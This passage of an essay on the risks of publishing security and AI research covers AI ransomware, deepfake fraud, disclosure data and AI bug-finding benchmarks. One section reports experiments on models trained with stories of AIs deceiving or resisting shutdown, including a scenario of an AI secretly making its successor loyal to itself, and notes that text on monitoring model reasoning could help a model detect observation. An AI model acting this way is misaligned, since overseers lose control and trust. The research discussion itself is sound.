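The team withheld other material, including scripts and records of requests to the model, for fear that attackers would use it. This limited the data hazard, but the idea itself was still in every headline, and the word "first" made it more conspicuous. Raz called the upload "definitely a stroke of luck" because people began discussing defences early. He also said coverage spread widely because the program "was presented as in the wild", so a good part of the publicity he welcomed came from the mistaken belief that attackers were already using it.

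Advice for biologists would have favoured a more modest demonstration. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* warns that demonstrating a threat in practice when theory would be enough can add to the information hazard, and it recommends taking as few steps as possible towards a real hazard. Raz and colleagues had a weaker case for putting their work where strangers would find it than for building it, which was reasonable because nobody could know from theory alone whether a model would manage the whole sequence.

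The documented benefits are modest. According to Raz, no major antivirus product had detected the program when the team uploaded it, but ESET could recognise the samples afterwards. Public discussion of defences also began sooner. The documented harm is a false alarm that lasted until the correction. According to *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, the prototype had not caused actual harm.

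Some criminals were already ahead of the researchers. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* describes a report by Anthropic, also from August 2025, on an extortion campaign in which a criminal used Anthropic's Claude Code tool to break into networks, choose what to steal and write ransom notes. CyberScoop reports that the campaign targeted at least 17 organisations. Some demands exceeded $500,000. That November, Google researchers identified what they called the first known use of AI-powered malware in a real attack, according to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025). Google listed PromptLock separately as an experimental proof of concept.

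NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, drew a connection in *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, which says that attackers "are now creating similar malware". But similarity is not evidence of copying, and Anthropic's case shows that criminals could reach much the same idea by themselves.

Attacks soon came closer to what Raz and colleagues had described. In July 2026, the security company Sysdig reported JadePuffer, which was "billed as" the first ransomware attack that an AI agent planned and carried out from beginning to end (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*). Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) more cautiously calls it one of the first documented cases and mentions direction by a human attacker. That November, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* described an attack in which human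 operators still did part of the work and an AI agent did the rest. The warning was therefore correct about where ransomware was heading, but it is unknown whether the warning sped up the change.

### False alarms, exaggeration and distrust

A warning can also do harm when no attacker reads it. People who respond to a false alarm have less time for real threats, and they may take the next warning less seriously. In the PromptLock case, ESET accurately reported the most important point, that it had seen no attacks. But it also called the threat "very real" in its press release and used its announcement to direct readers to its own paper on AI for defenders. A security company has a commercial reason to make a threat sound urgent, even when everything it says is true.

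Sometimes the description of the threat is wrong. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker et al., 2025) described a world in which AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks. The April working paper came from researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and staff of Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. In September, the trade publication article *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) said that the study covered 2,800 incidents and that the figure "isn't theoretical".

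Security researchers then looked at the paper's evidence. The paper cited advisories from the US government's cybersecurity agency, but Gooding (2025) reports in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of them mentioned AI. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". MIT took it offline by 31 October, more than six months after the date on the paper, and Techzine reported that a revised version was on the way.

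Bostrom's definition excludes this case because the information was false, but the case is still relevant to how researchers should describe real threats. A company that believed the figure might have bought protection against AI when it needed better backups. A reader who saw the figure discredited might have dismissed Anthropic's extortion case as another exaggeration. Bostrom describes a related danger, in which able researchers avoid subjects that attract cranks to protect their own reputations. Enough exaggerated claims could keep such researchers from studying AI threats.

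Secrecy can also prolong a false alarm by making a claim harder to check. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. As a precaution, they withheld its genetic sequence until someone developed a treatment. Lewis and colleagues point out that this severely restricted how many groups could develop one. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

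Warnings about fake content can also make people distrust genuine content. OpenAI hoped people would learn to be more sceptical during GPT-2's staged release, but this helps only if they mainly doubt false material. Suppose ten articles in a thousand are fabricated, and a warning leads readers to disbelieve a random tenth of all the articles. They will reject one fabricated article and 99 genuine ones. A politician caught on a genuine recording can also plausibly claim that it is fake, an advantage that writers on deepfakes call the liar's dividend. A warning should do less of this damage if it explains how to check a source, or which kinds of recording are easy to fake, than if it only says that fakes are now convincing.

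### When AI models learn from the warnings

Published text can also affect AI systems directly. Developers train language models on huge collections of internet text, including research papers, news stories and fiction about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model might learn from these texts that AIs behave this way, and then do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. Bostrom's typology includes a loosely similar human case, the template hazard, in which people pick up habits from a bad role model without noticing.

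Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled experiments on the idea. They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that differed in what they had read about AI during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training:

| Model | Text about AI in its training data |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Whatever the web data contained |
| Filtered | Most discussion of AI removed |
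| Extra misalignment | Web data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs misbehave |
| Extra alignment | Web data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs behave well |

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions. Each question put an AI assistant in a difficult situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. In one example, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 questions, drawn from textbooks, tested whether any effect carried over to situations that the documents had not targeted.

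| Model | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra misalignment | 51% | 40% |
| Extra alignment | 9% | 6% |

Training text about AI clearly changed the models' answers, but the evidence that warnings do harm is weaker than the evidence that good examples help. The extra stories of misbehaviour raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the questions they targeted and had no effect on the others. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so both rates are close to chance. The gap between the unfiltered and filtered models is larger, but the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as hostile portrayals, so the result does not isolate the effect of warnings.

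Before releasing a pretrained model, developers usually give it further training, called post-training, to make it helpful and safe. When Tice and colleagues post-trained all four models and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one with extra alignment stories.

The model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned clearly what it looks like. However, versions that received such stories only late in pretraining stayed more misaligned after post-training.

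The experiment tested small models on multiple-choice questions, and the researchers could not afford to repeat each training run to see how much the results vary by chance. The models' post-training also omitted several methods that leading developers use. The experiment does not measure the effect of publishing one more paper, since the extra stories made up about 1% of the training data, or roughly 2,800 documents for each targeted question, far more than any single author contributes.

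Adding examples of good behaviour worked best, and it means developers don't have to find every bad example. Even when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of pretraining, the final rate was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. The method lowered average scores on ordinary tests of ability by two to four percentage points. It did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts misbehaving much more widely. Someone with bad intentions could also use the method to give a model bad values, although Tice and colleagues think there are simpler ways to do that.

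Filtering the pretraining data is the more obvious remedy, but it removes useful text along with the harmful. The filter in the experiment discarded more than 9% of the data, and the resulting model was trained on few examples of an AI making a serious choice well. Filtering out all discussion of AI risks might also make a model less useful to people who study those risks.

Authors can help keep their documents out of AI training data by including a marker string, a unique run of characters that developers can search for to find and exclude those documents. People who write tests for AI models already do this with their questions. The marker works only if developers look for it, and it is lost when a journalist summarises the paper or someone copies out a paragraph.

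Filtering and markers make most sense for text that would give a model practical help in misbehaving. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. An author can reduce the hazard of a model reading such text by leaving out details, much as with a human attacker.

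## When does publication help defenders more than attackers?

The same paper may help one reader build a defence and another plan an attack. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "offence-defence balance of knowledge" for how much a piece of knowledge helps attackers relative to defenders. They adapted the idea from international relations, where scholars ask whether a weapon such as the machine gun favours attackers or defenders. Their framework divides the balance into factors that a researcher can consider separately, for a whole field or a single paper.

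### Two earlier models

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) explained why computer security experts say "there is no security through obscurity" while a Second World War slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships." He compared how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Publishing a program's code mostly helps defenders if outsiders can spot mistakes and suggest repairs. Publishing a military plan mostly helps the enemy, because the army already knows who its defenders are and can give them orders privately.

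Swire also pointed out that secrecy works best against a first attack. Someone who can easily test a defence many times will learn how it works even if nobody publishes anything, as happens with firewalls and mass-market software. The same applies to a chatbot, since a user can try hundreds of wordings in an afternoon. Keeping a jailbreak secret therefore probably delays attackers less than keeping a military plan secret.

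Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, asked when a government should release information that terrorists could use. In their model, the government and the terrorists both search for weak points, and published information speeds up both searches. Releasing it is worthwhile if the government, with help from outside analysts, finds and fixes weak points much faster than the terrorists find them. When the government already knows about a weak point, release makes more sense if the terrorists probably know about it too and publicity would improve protection.

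One example is the fingerprint system that screened visitors to the United States. Two researchers used public data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could exploit the system by presenting poor-quality prints. They also found that asking people with poor prints to present more fingers would improve screening even if terrorists knew the rule, and the government began adopting a version of this. The researchers could not have found the weakness or the remedy if the data had been secret.

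Shapiro and Siegel assumed that a whole society can usually make better use of information than a terrorist group can. That was reasonable in 2010, when a small underground group typically had almost no capacity for research. A group with access to a capable AI model has much more help, although its opponents have the same help.

### What each side gains

Publication does less damage if attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers may discover a method themselves or learn it from each other, and a researcher has to consider all attackers, not only the most capable.

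Attackers also have to absorb and apply published research. Many never read it, and others lack the money, equipment or background knowledge to use it. Defensive research can sometimes help attackers, for example when a description of a detector shows how to avoid it. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes a study whose public release omitted both patches and exploit instructions while private disclosure was under way, presumably because a patch can show where a flaw is. Knowledge of attacks doesn't always help defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that the design of a uranium centrifuge is no use to somebody building a bunker.

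A published warning is valuable to defenders when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one matters, but it is redundant if the technology has a single obvious misuse. Large technology companies may gain little from publication because they employ many AI researchers and would often discover the result themselves. A small firm might not discover it, but it probably wouldn't read the paper either.

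Shevlane and Dafoe add three factors that apply only to defenders, one of which is how many more people or organisations would start looking for a solution after publication. Researchers cannot assume that many will. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counted 189 papers on attacks and 90 on defences at security venues, although AI venues were much more balanced, with 332 and 297. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Half came with source code or prompts. Only eight reported vulnerabilities, restricted access or gave defenders advice specific to language models, and the proportion was the same whether or not the researchers had released code or prompts.

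Another factor is whether an effective solution exists. A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be part of how the system works. Drones, for example, can approach an oil facility along too many paths to block. The last factor is whether a solution can reach the people who need it, which is much easier when one organisation can apply it for everyone.

The severity of the possible harm affects how much is at stake, but not whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe give no formula for combining the factors, and they acknowledge that measuring and weighing them would take much more work. Two careful researchers could still disagree about the same paper, but they could at least identify which factor they disagreed about.

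### The Goldilocks zone

The attackers who gain most from publication are those who can use a result but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Less capable attackers cannot use the result, and more capable ones would probably have found it anyway.

A paper, its code and a model's weights help different attackers. A paper can help even very capable attackers if it contains a scientific insight that only a handful of people could have had. Code helps less skilled attackers, who could not write the program from the paper as a skilled programmer could. Weights matter most to people who cannot afford to train the model themselves. A researcher who publishes the paper but withholds the code therefore hinders mainly less skilled attackers, along with some less skilled defenders. Others may soon publish the missing tools.

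AI has since made it easier to apply results. PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers, observed that working out a vulnerability from its patch used to take time, skill and motivation, but now increasingly takes "curiosity, a public repository and access to an LLM". AI has also made some results easier to discover, so a capable attacker may need the paper less. If discovering and applying results become easier at the same rate, the Goldilocks zone moves towards less skilled people, who are far more numerous.

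A paper's scientific novelty is a poor guide to its danger. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that even a minor improvement can be alarming if it makes attacks cheaper, because attackers and defenders have unequal resources. A paper that only automates a known fraud might teach an expert nothing and still enable thousands more people to commit it.

### Patching software and patching society

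Shevlane and Dafoe think publication often improves software security because vendors can fix most bugs quickly, completely and for everyone. They doubt that the same is true of AI. An AI system that imitates a person's voice or writing can impersonate them wherever people deal with each other, including on the phone, in email and at the bank, and the weakness it exploits may be an ordinary and useful part of social life.

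In Shevlane and Dafoe's example of a chief executive's cloned voice, each company would have to change a useful habit separately. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software vulnerabilities does.

Recent frauds support their pessimism. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, November 2026) describes American charges against three people accused of using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers. According to prosecutors, a caller posing as the chief executive would ask an employee, usually in accounts, for help with a confidential transaction, then tell the employee to contact a lawyer at a large international firm, whom the fraudsters also impersonated. One defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script for persuading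 victims not to discuss the matter with colleagues.

The usual advice is to check a payment request with a second person, but here the fraudsters supplied the second person. Calling back still works if the employee uses a number the company already had, but a general warning to "verify" would not have helped much. Families face a similar problem. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports a voice expert's advice that every family agree on a safe word. This costs nothing, but no central authority can do it for every household.

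News reports are weak evidence about how well such measures work, since an employee who hangs up on a fraudster rarely makes the news. But the frauds do show that some companies remain vulnerable despite years of public warnings.

There is also some evidence that people have begun to distrust genuine recordings, possibly as a side effect of warnings. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, asked 1,768 volunteers to judge whether recordings were real or fake in an online game, and compared the results with those of a similar study from 2021. Players correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes, nearly the same as the earlier 72.9%, but only 64.1% of the genuine recordings, down from 72.7%.

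The players had therefore become more suspicious without getting better at spotting fakes. The comparison is imperfect because the volunteers chose to take part and the two studies used different recordings. It also can't show whether warnings caused the suspicion, which might be a sensible response to better fakes. Practice helped only a little, even though the game showed players the right answer every time. They averaged 67% in their first five rounds, and those who had played more than 15 averaged 71%.

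Software and social weaknesses differ less than Shevlane and Dafoe's examples suggest. Some social weaknesses can be fixed centrally. For example, a bank that delayed large payments to unfamiliar accounts would protect even customers who had never heard of voice cloning. Meanwhile, it has become harder to protect software by patching it, because attackers can study a public patch before everyone has installed it. PentesterLab even suggests that maintainers may need to disguise security fixes as routine cleanups. Whatever kind of system is at risk, a finder should therefore ask who can apply the solution and how many people that one decision would protect.

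### Can software detect the fakes?

Society would need fewer new habits if software could reliably detect AI-generated material. Grover's developers hoped for this when they released their generator. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that attackers can also use a detector to check their own output and keep only what passes. When Grover's developers removed the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless they trained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count attackers' use of detectors as a reason not to make them freely available.

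*Whetstones* (2026) defends the opposite choice for malicious software. It describes an open-source detector and an attack program. The researchers withheld the attack program and published only its general design and statistics on its behaviour. They argue that to evade the detector, a program must look harmless on eight measures at once, which restricts what it can do. On this view, publishing a detector is safe if evading it forces attackers to give up most of what they wanted. That seems more plausible for malware, which has to do something harmful on the machine, than for a cloned voice, which only has to sound right.

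Detectors also tend to do worse outside the laboratory. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that one detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on a standard test and 34.8% on fakes collected from the internet. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. At the higher rate, a company using the detector to screen calls would miss about a third of the fraudsters and question about a third of its real callers.

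Müller and Choong's own detector did much better, with 94.5% accuracy, but they caution that detectors often fail on speech from unfamiliar generators. Most detectors also need the whole recording, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), so they cannot give an accounts clerk an answer while the caller is still talking.

A researcher can count detection as a benefit of publishing only if somebody is likely to run the detector where the attack happens. Publishing a voice-cloning tool so that others can build detectors does little for a company that has no detector on its phone system.

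### If someone else would publish it anyway

Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the argument some researchers make that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose ten groups have the same dangerous result, and each publishes because it expects the other nine to. The result becomes public even if all ten would have preferred to keep it private.

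A researcher who follows the rule of ignoring what other groups might publish has to count the full benefit of publication as well as the full harm, so the rule does not always favour secrecy. The researcher still has to consider the chance that attackers will discover the method themselves, since no agreement among researchers would stop them.

The best objection to withholding a result is that one researcher cannot control what the rest of the field publishes. Suppose twenty other groups could produce the same result, and each independently has a 90% chance of withholding it. The chance that all twenty withhold it is only about 12%. A careful researcher who stays silent will probably see someone else publish, perhaps with less thought for defenders, and will have lost the chance to release a warning alongside some mitigation.

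This objection is strong when many groups are close to the same result and nobody can make them cooperate. It is much weaker when there are only two other groups, because the chance that both withhold is then 81%. Shevlane and Dafoe's question works well for a conference or a funder, which can set a policy for many researchers. An individual finder should also consider how many others would follow the same policy, but should be suspicious of a convenient answer, because "they would have published anyway" is hard to check and could excuse almost any publication.

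Shevlane and Dafoe also warn researchers against judging a paper only by its present weaknesses, and recommend considering the family of methods that will probably grow out of it. Some critics thought GPT-2 posed no disinformation risk because its text was hard to control, but later models, including Grover, soon gave users more control. The advice is sensible, although the further ahead a researcher looks, the more the assessment depends on guesswork.

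### Counting the years of exposure

Suppose that, without publication, attackers would start using a new threat in year 3 and defenders would have an effective defence in year 5. Society would be exposed for two years. These figures are invented for illustration.

| Scenario | Threat arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No publication | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 |
| Publication mainly helps defenders | Year 2.5 | Year 3 | 0.5 |
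| Publication mainly helps attackers | Year 2 | Year 4.8 | 2.8 |

In the second scenario, publication brings the threat forward by half a year and the defence by two years, so society is exposed for much less time. In the last scenario, publication brings the threat forward by a year and the defence by only 0.2 years, so exposure rises to 2.8 years. If publication brings the threat forward by *a* years and the defence by *d* years, and the threat still arrives first, exposure changes by *a* − *d* years, so publication shortens it when *d* is larger than *a*.

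How soon attackers would have had the method anyway limits *a*. If they would have had it within a month, publication can bring the threat forward by a month at most. *d* depends on how many people start work on a defence and how hard the defence is to spread. If no defence is possible, publication can only start the harm sooner, unless it persuades people not to create the threat, as the scientists who wrote about mirror bacteria hoped.

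The calculation treats every year of exposure as equally harmful and assumes that the defence reaches everyone at once, but real defences rarely do. If large banks adopt one in year 3 and small firms in year 8, the average doesn't show who is still losing money. Shapiro and Siegel make a related point about terrorism, where protecting one target can lead attackers to choose another. Similarly, a fraudster who can no longer fool banks may well start calling pensioners.

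### Three cases

The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* says the most important misconception in this area is that there is an offence-defence balance. This is a fair warning against judging AI research as a whole. It has less force against Shevlane and Dafoe's method, because a researcher can apply their factors to one piece of knowledge at a time. Their general conclusion about AI is easier to criticise than the framework behind it.

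The table gives rough judgements for a bug in a web browser, fraud with cloned voices, and a new computational method for designing biological agents.

| Factor | Browser bug | Voice-clone fraud | Biological design method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often | Yes, many already have | Few could discover it |
| Can they apply it? | Easily, with exploit code | Easily, with a few seconds of speech | Only with laboratory skills |
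| Would publication attract defenders? | Yes, starting with the vendor | Some, but few can change payment habits | Yes, among specialists |
| Is there an effective solution? | Usually a patch | Partial, such as call-backs and payment delays | Sometimes a vaccine or drug |
| Who has to apply it? | The vendor, then users | Banks, firms and families | Health systems worldwide |
| Which side gains more? | Defenders, once a patch is ready | Defenders from a warning, attackers from a better tool | Probably attackers, from full details |

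Whether publishing research on voice-clone fraud helps defenders more than attackers depends on what the researcher publishes. Describing the fake-lawyer trick helps accounts staff and tells existing fraudsters little, because they already use it. Releasing a more convincing cloning tool would help fraudsters immediately, but would help defenders only if they had detectors, which most companies don't.

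The biological case is the hardest to judge. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, which removes one of the main ways publication could help. But Shapiro and Siegel point out that sharing pathogen genomes can speed up vaccine development and free money that governments would otherwise spend on stockpiling medicines. A researcher deciding whether to publish a new method would have to ask whether vaccine developers could use it as quickly as an attacker could, and whether they needed every detail to be public.

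Even a clear answer would not settle whether to publish, because Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out every benefit unrelated to security, including economic growth, scientific progress, international cooperation and greater civilian control over science. A method for designing biological agents might also lead to new medicines that could save more lives than the method puts at risk. But when the worst case is an epidemic, a researcher would need much better evidence that the benefit is larger than a general belief that open science does good.

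## What has happened after past disclosures?

A researcher who uses Shevlane and Dafoe's factors to assess a paper has to guess how much publication would speed up a fix, how many attacks it would provoke, and how soon someone else would have found the same thing. Software security has data on all of these, because vendors, coordinators and antivirus companies keep dated records. But nobody has run an experiment that randomly assigned vulnerabilities to be published or kept secret. The people who find vulnerabilities choose which ones to publish, so every estimate depends on how well the analyst accounted for that choice.

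### Do vendors fix faster?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues published the best-known study of how disclosure affects patching, first in a 2006 conference paper and then in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They compared how quickly vendors patched public and secret vulnerabilities. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch on a particular day while the flaw was secret, publication would raise that chance to about 2.4%. Publishing immediately, with no private period, brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

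This supports the claim that publicity puts pressure on firms. But the records are from the early 2000s, when vendors had much less practice at handling reports, and a later analysis of the data gave less clear-cut results.

*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog Shape of Code, analyzes data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora and colleagues had shared. Public vulnerabilities went unpatched for longer than those only the vendor knew about, the opposite of what the pressure argument predicts. The blogger suspected that finders reported the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fixed dangerous flaws first. A statistical model that accounted for severity, year, small vendors and open-source software seemed to give the predicted result. The blogger concluded that patches for private reports took 35% longer, or 63% longer in a revised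 version.

That reading looks mistaken. The model estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so a figure 35% higher for private reports would mean vendors fixed those flaws sooner. For a flaw of average severity, the published coefficients imply that private reports got faster patches in 2001 and 2002 and slower ones in 2003. The model also fitted the data poorly and is too rough to overturn the original study, but it shows how easily the answer can change with the year and the kind of flaw finders choose to publish.

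A released patch also doesn't protect anyone until they install it. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI is changing the search for software vulnerabilities, cites research in which companies could take more than six months to patch client software on 90% of their machines. Getting a patch 29 days sooner helps a company much less if it takes six months to install it, especially if attackers learn of the flaw on the day it becomes public. The review also cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely.

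### Do attacks rise?

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched records of files downloaded by 11 million machines for malicious files that exploited vulnerabilities before they were publicly disclosed. They found 18 such vulnerabilities, and the attacks before disclosure lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

Both sides of the disclosure debate can cite these 18 cases. Attackers exploited the flaws for most of a year without defenders knowing about them, the danger Rauch had warned of in 1999. But far fewer attacks took place while the flaws were secret, and publication seems to have allowed other attackers to exploit them too.

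The increase of five orders of magnitude is a maximum, not an average, and it started from small numbers. Some of it may also come from better detection, because security companies can recognise an attack more easily once they know what it exploits. Vendors often release a patch at about the same time as the description, and attackers can study both, so the figure doesn't separate the effect of publishing the description from that of releasing the patch.

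Bilge and Dumitraş looked only for vulnerabilities that attackers were using, but most vulnerabilities are never known to be attacked. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, followed about 133,500 vulnerabilities for three months after publication and found reports of attacks on about 1% of them. Publication cannot have started all of those attacks, because 57% of the exploited vulnerabilities in the products of 13 large American organisations were already under attack on the day they became public.

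Finders sometimes publish working exploit code as well as a description. For their *Prioritization to Prediction* series, Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, examined 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited and concluded that releasing exploit code early tended to favour attackers over defenders. The sample included only exploited vulnerabilities, so it can't show how often releasing code leads to an attack. Mosk describes the link between published code and attacks as loose, since much of the code that researchers publish is never used in attacks, and many attacks rely on unpublished code.

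A finder can reasonably conclude that publication rarely leads to an attack, but that when it does, attacks can increase enormously. The average is therefore a poor guide to any single vulnerability. A flaw in a browser that a billion people use is much more likely to be among the 1% than a flaw in an obscure website plugin.

### Would someone else have found it?

Two studies in 2017 estimated how often someone else finds a vulnerability that has already been discovered, and their estimates differed by a factor of about three. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of RAND, studied zero-days that their holders had kept private and estimated that other people find about 5.7% of them each year. At that rate, someone else would find between 1% and 2% of them during a 90-day disclosure window. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities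 in browsers, Android and other widely used software, and estimated that at least two parties independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year.

Differences between the samples explain much of the gap. People who keep a zero-day for their own use have reason to choose one that others are unlikely to notice. Many researchers look for bugs in browsers and phones, often hoping for a reward, so two people are more likely to report the same bug. There is probably no single rate of rediscovery, because the rate depends on how many people are searching the same code and how similar their methods are.

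AI could raise both rates. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the disclosure window ended. This is only one case, but researchers have also begun testing how easily one AI system can find what another has found.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) collected 95 vulnerabilities that the security company AISLE had found with its AI analyser in eight open-source projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL. The researchers gave ten small or inexpensive models the vulnerable versions of the code, told them which files to examine and had each model try each bug eight times. In half of the attempts, the model first wrote itself a short briefing on how the code worked. The researchers counted a match only if the model correctly identified the bug's location, cause,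 conditions for attack and impact.

With the briefings, the ten models together found 84 of the 95 bugs, and adding the runs without briefings raised the total to 85. The best single model found 65 in four attempts, for $128. Three cheap models found 70 in a total of twelve attempts, for $66. On average, a single attempt found only 68% of what the same model found in four, and different models tended to miss different bugs. Someone who runs one model once can easily miss a particular bug, but many people running different models would probably find most of the bugs.

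The test was easier than real rediscovery in one important way, because the models were pointed to the right files, which an attacker would have to find. All 95 bugs were also public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. AISLE built the benchmark, its staff and affiliates ran the test, and an AI model judged the answers without a human audit. The test didn't measure how many of the models' other reports were false alarms, which an attacker would have to sort through.

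In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) reported much less success at rediscovering bugs, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep them secret. They tested three models on six bugs linked to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners because of its ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Each model had three attempts at each bug and was told which file to search. Only six of the 54 attempts found the intended bug. Five of those six were by GPT-5.5 and covered two different bugs. GPT-5.5 also found a third bug while looking for something else.

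The models suggested 53 bugs. Most were plausible problems in the right file, but not the bug that the public patch had fixed. The experiment made only three attempts per bug, so it could easily have missed a success that happens one time in twenty. David and Gervais also call one of the models Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list has a date in May 2025 and looks like that of an older model, so they may have tested a weaker one.

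The two results, 84 out of 95 and six out of 54, are less contradictory than they look. All six Mythos-linked bugs were in C code, the language of much of the software underneath operating systems and networks. In HoF-Bench, the median model found 81% of the bugs in JavaScript but only 31% of those in C, even after four attempts. The figure of 84 also combines forty attempts at each bug, whereas David and Gervais made nine.

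Neither test measures how soon a stranger would find a bug by chance, but both offer a finder some practical guidance. Anyone with a few dollars and a public model can probably find a simple flaw in a web application. A subtle flaw in an operating system may stay secret for longer, although that extra time is shrinking. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, came out four months after Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own comparison on browser vulnerabilities, GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview.

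### Twice as many vulnerabilities in 2026

From January to October 2026, organisations published 89,749 CVE records, the numbered entries in the main public list of software vulnerabilities, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. AI probably explains part of the increase, but fewer than 3% of the new records name an AI system as the finder, and most name no tool at all. Lbath and colleagues searched public records for signs that vendors were falling behind or attackers were speeding up, and found little sign of either.

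In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors and allows 120 days for a fix, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. It rose to 148 days in the latest quarter, but that figure comes from only 28 fixed cases over six weeks. Google's Chrome browser team reduced its median for outside reports from 50 days in 2020–2023 to 36–45 days in 2026. The team fixed bugs credited to AI in 16 to 26 days, perhaps because those reports were better documented or the bugs were simpler.

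Software maintainers describe something quite different. Some speak of a "Vulnpocalypse", a flood of reports they have no time to handle. The Zero Day Initiative's figures are poorly suited to detecting such a flood. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI finder, and the median covers only flaws that vendors fixed, so a report that sits unread for a year doesn't affect it.

Lbath and colleagues also counted how many reports led to a fix, and these counts support the maintainers' complaint much more. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 165 of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic had sent them directly, or about 5%, and 25% of the 1,871 that a security firm had reviewed first. They had fixed 82 of the 87 reports that Google's Big Sleep project had selected and sent. Many of Anthropic's reports were probably recent, so the low share partly reflects how little time maintainers had had to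 fix them. Maintainers had faced large batches of unfixed reports before. An automated tool that tests the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, sent 8,387 reports between 2019 and 2023, and developers fixed 26% of them within 90 days.

So Arora's result may no longer apply to much open-source software. Publishing can push a company to prioritize a fix, but it can't give an unpaid maintainer more time, and the extra pressure may simply delay work on someone else's bug.

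### Are attackers getting faster?

Here the public records conflict more openly with accounts from the security industry. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reports that the average time between a patch and the first observed attack has fallen below zero, meaning that attacks typically begin before the patch. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited vulnerabilities, finds no such trend in the share exploited on or before the day of disclosure. Lbath and colleagues compare these claims with the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

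| Source of the figures | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
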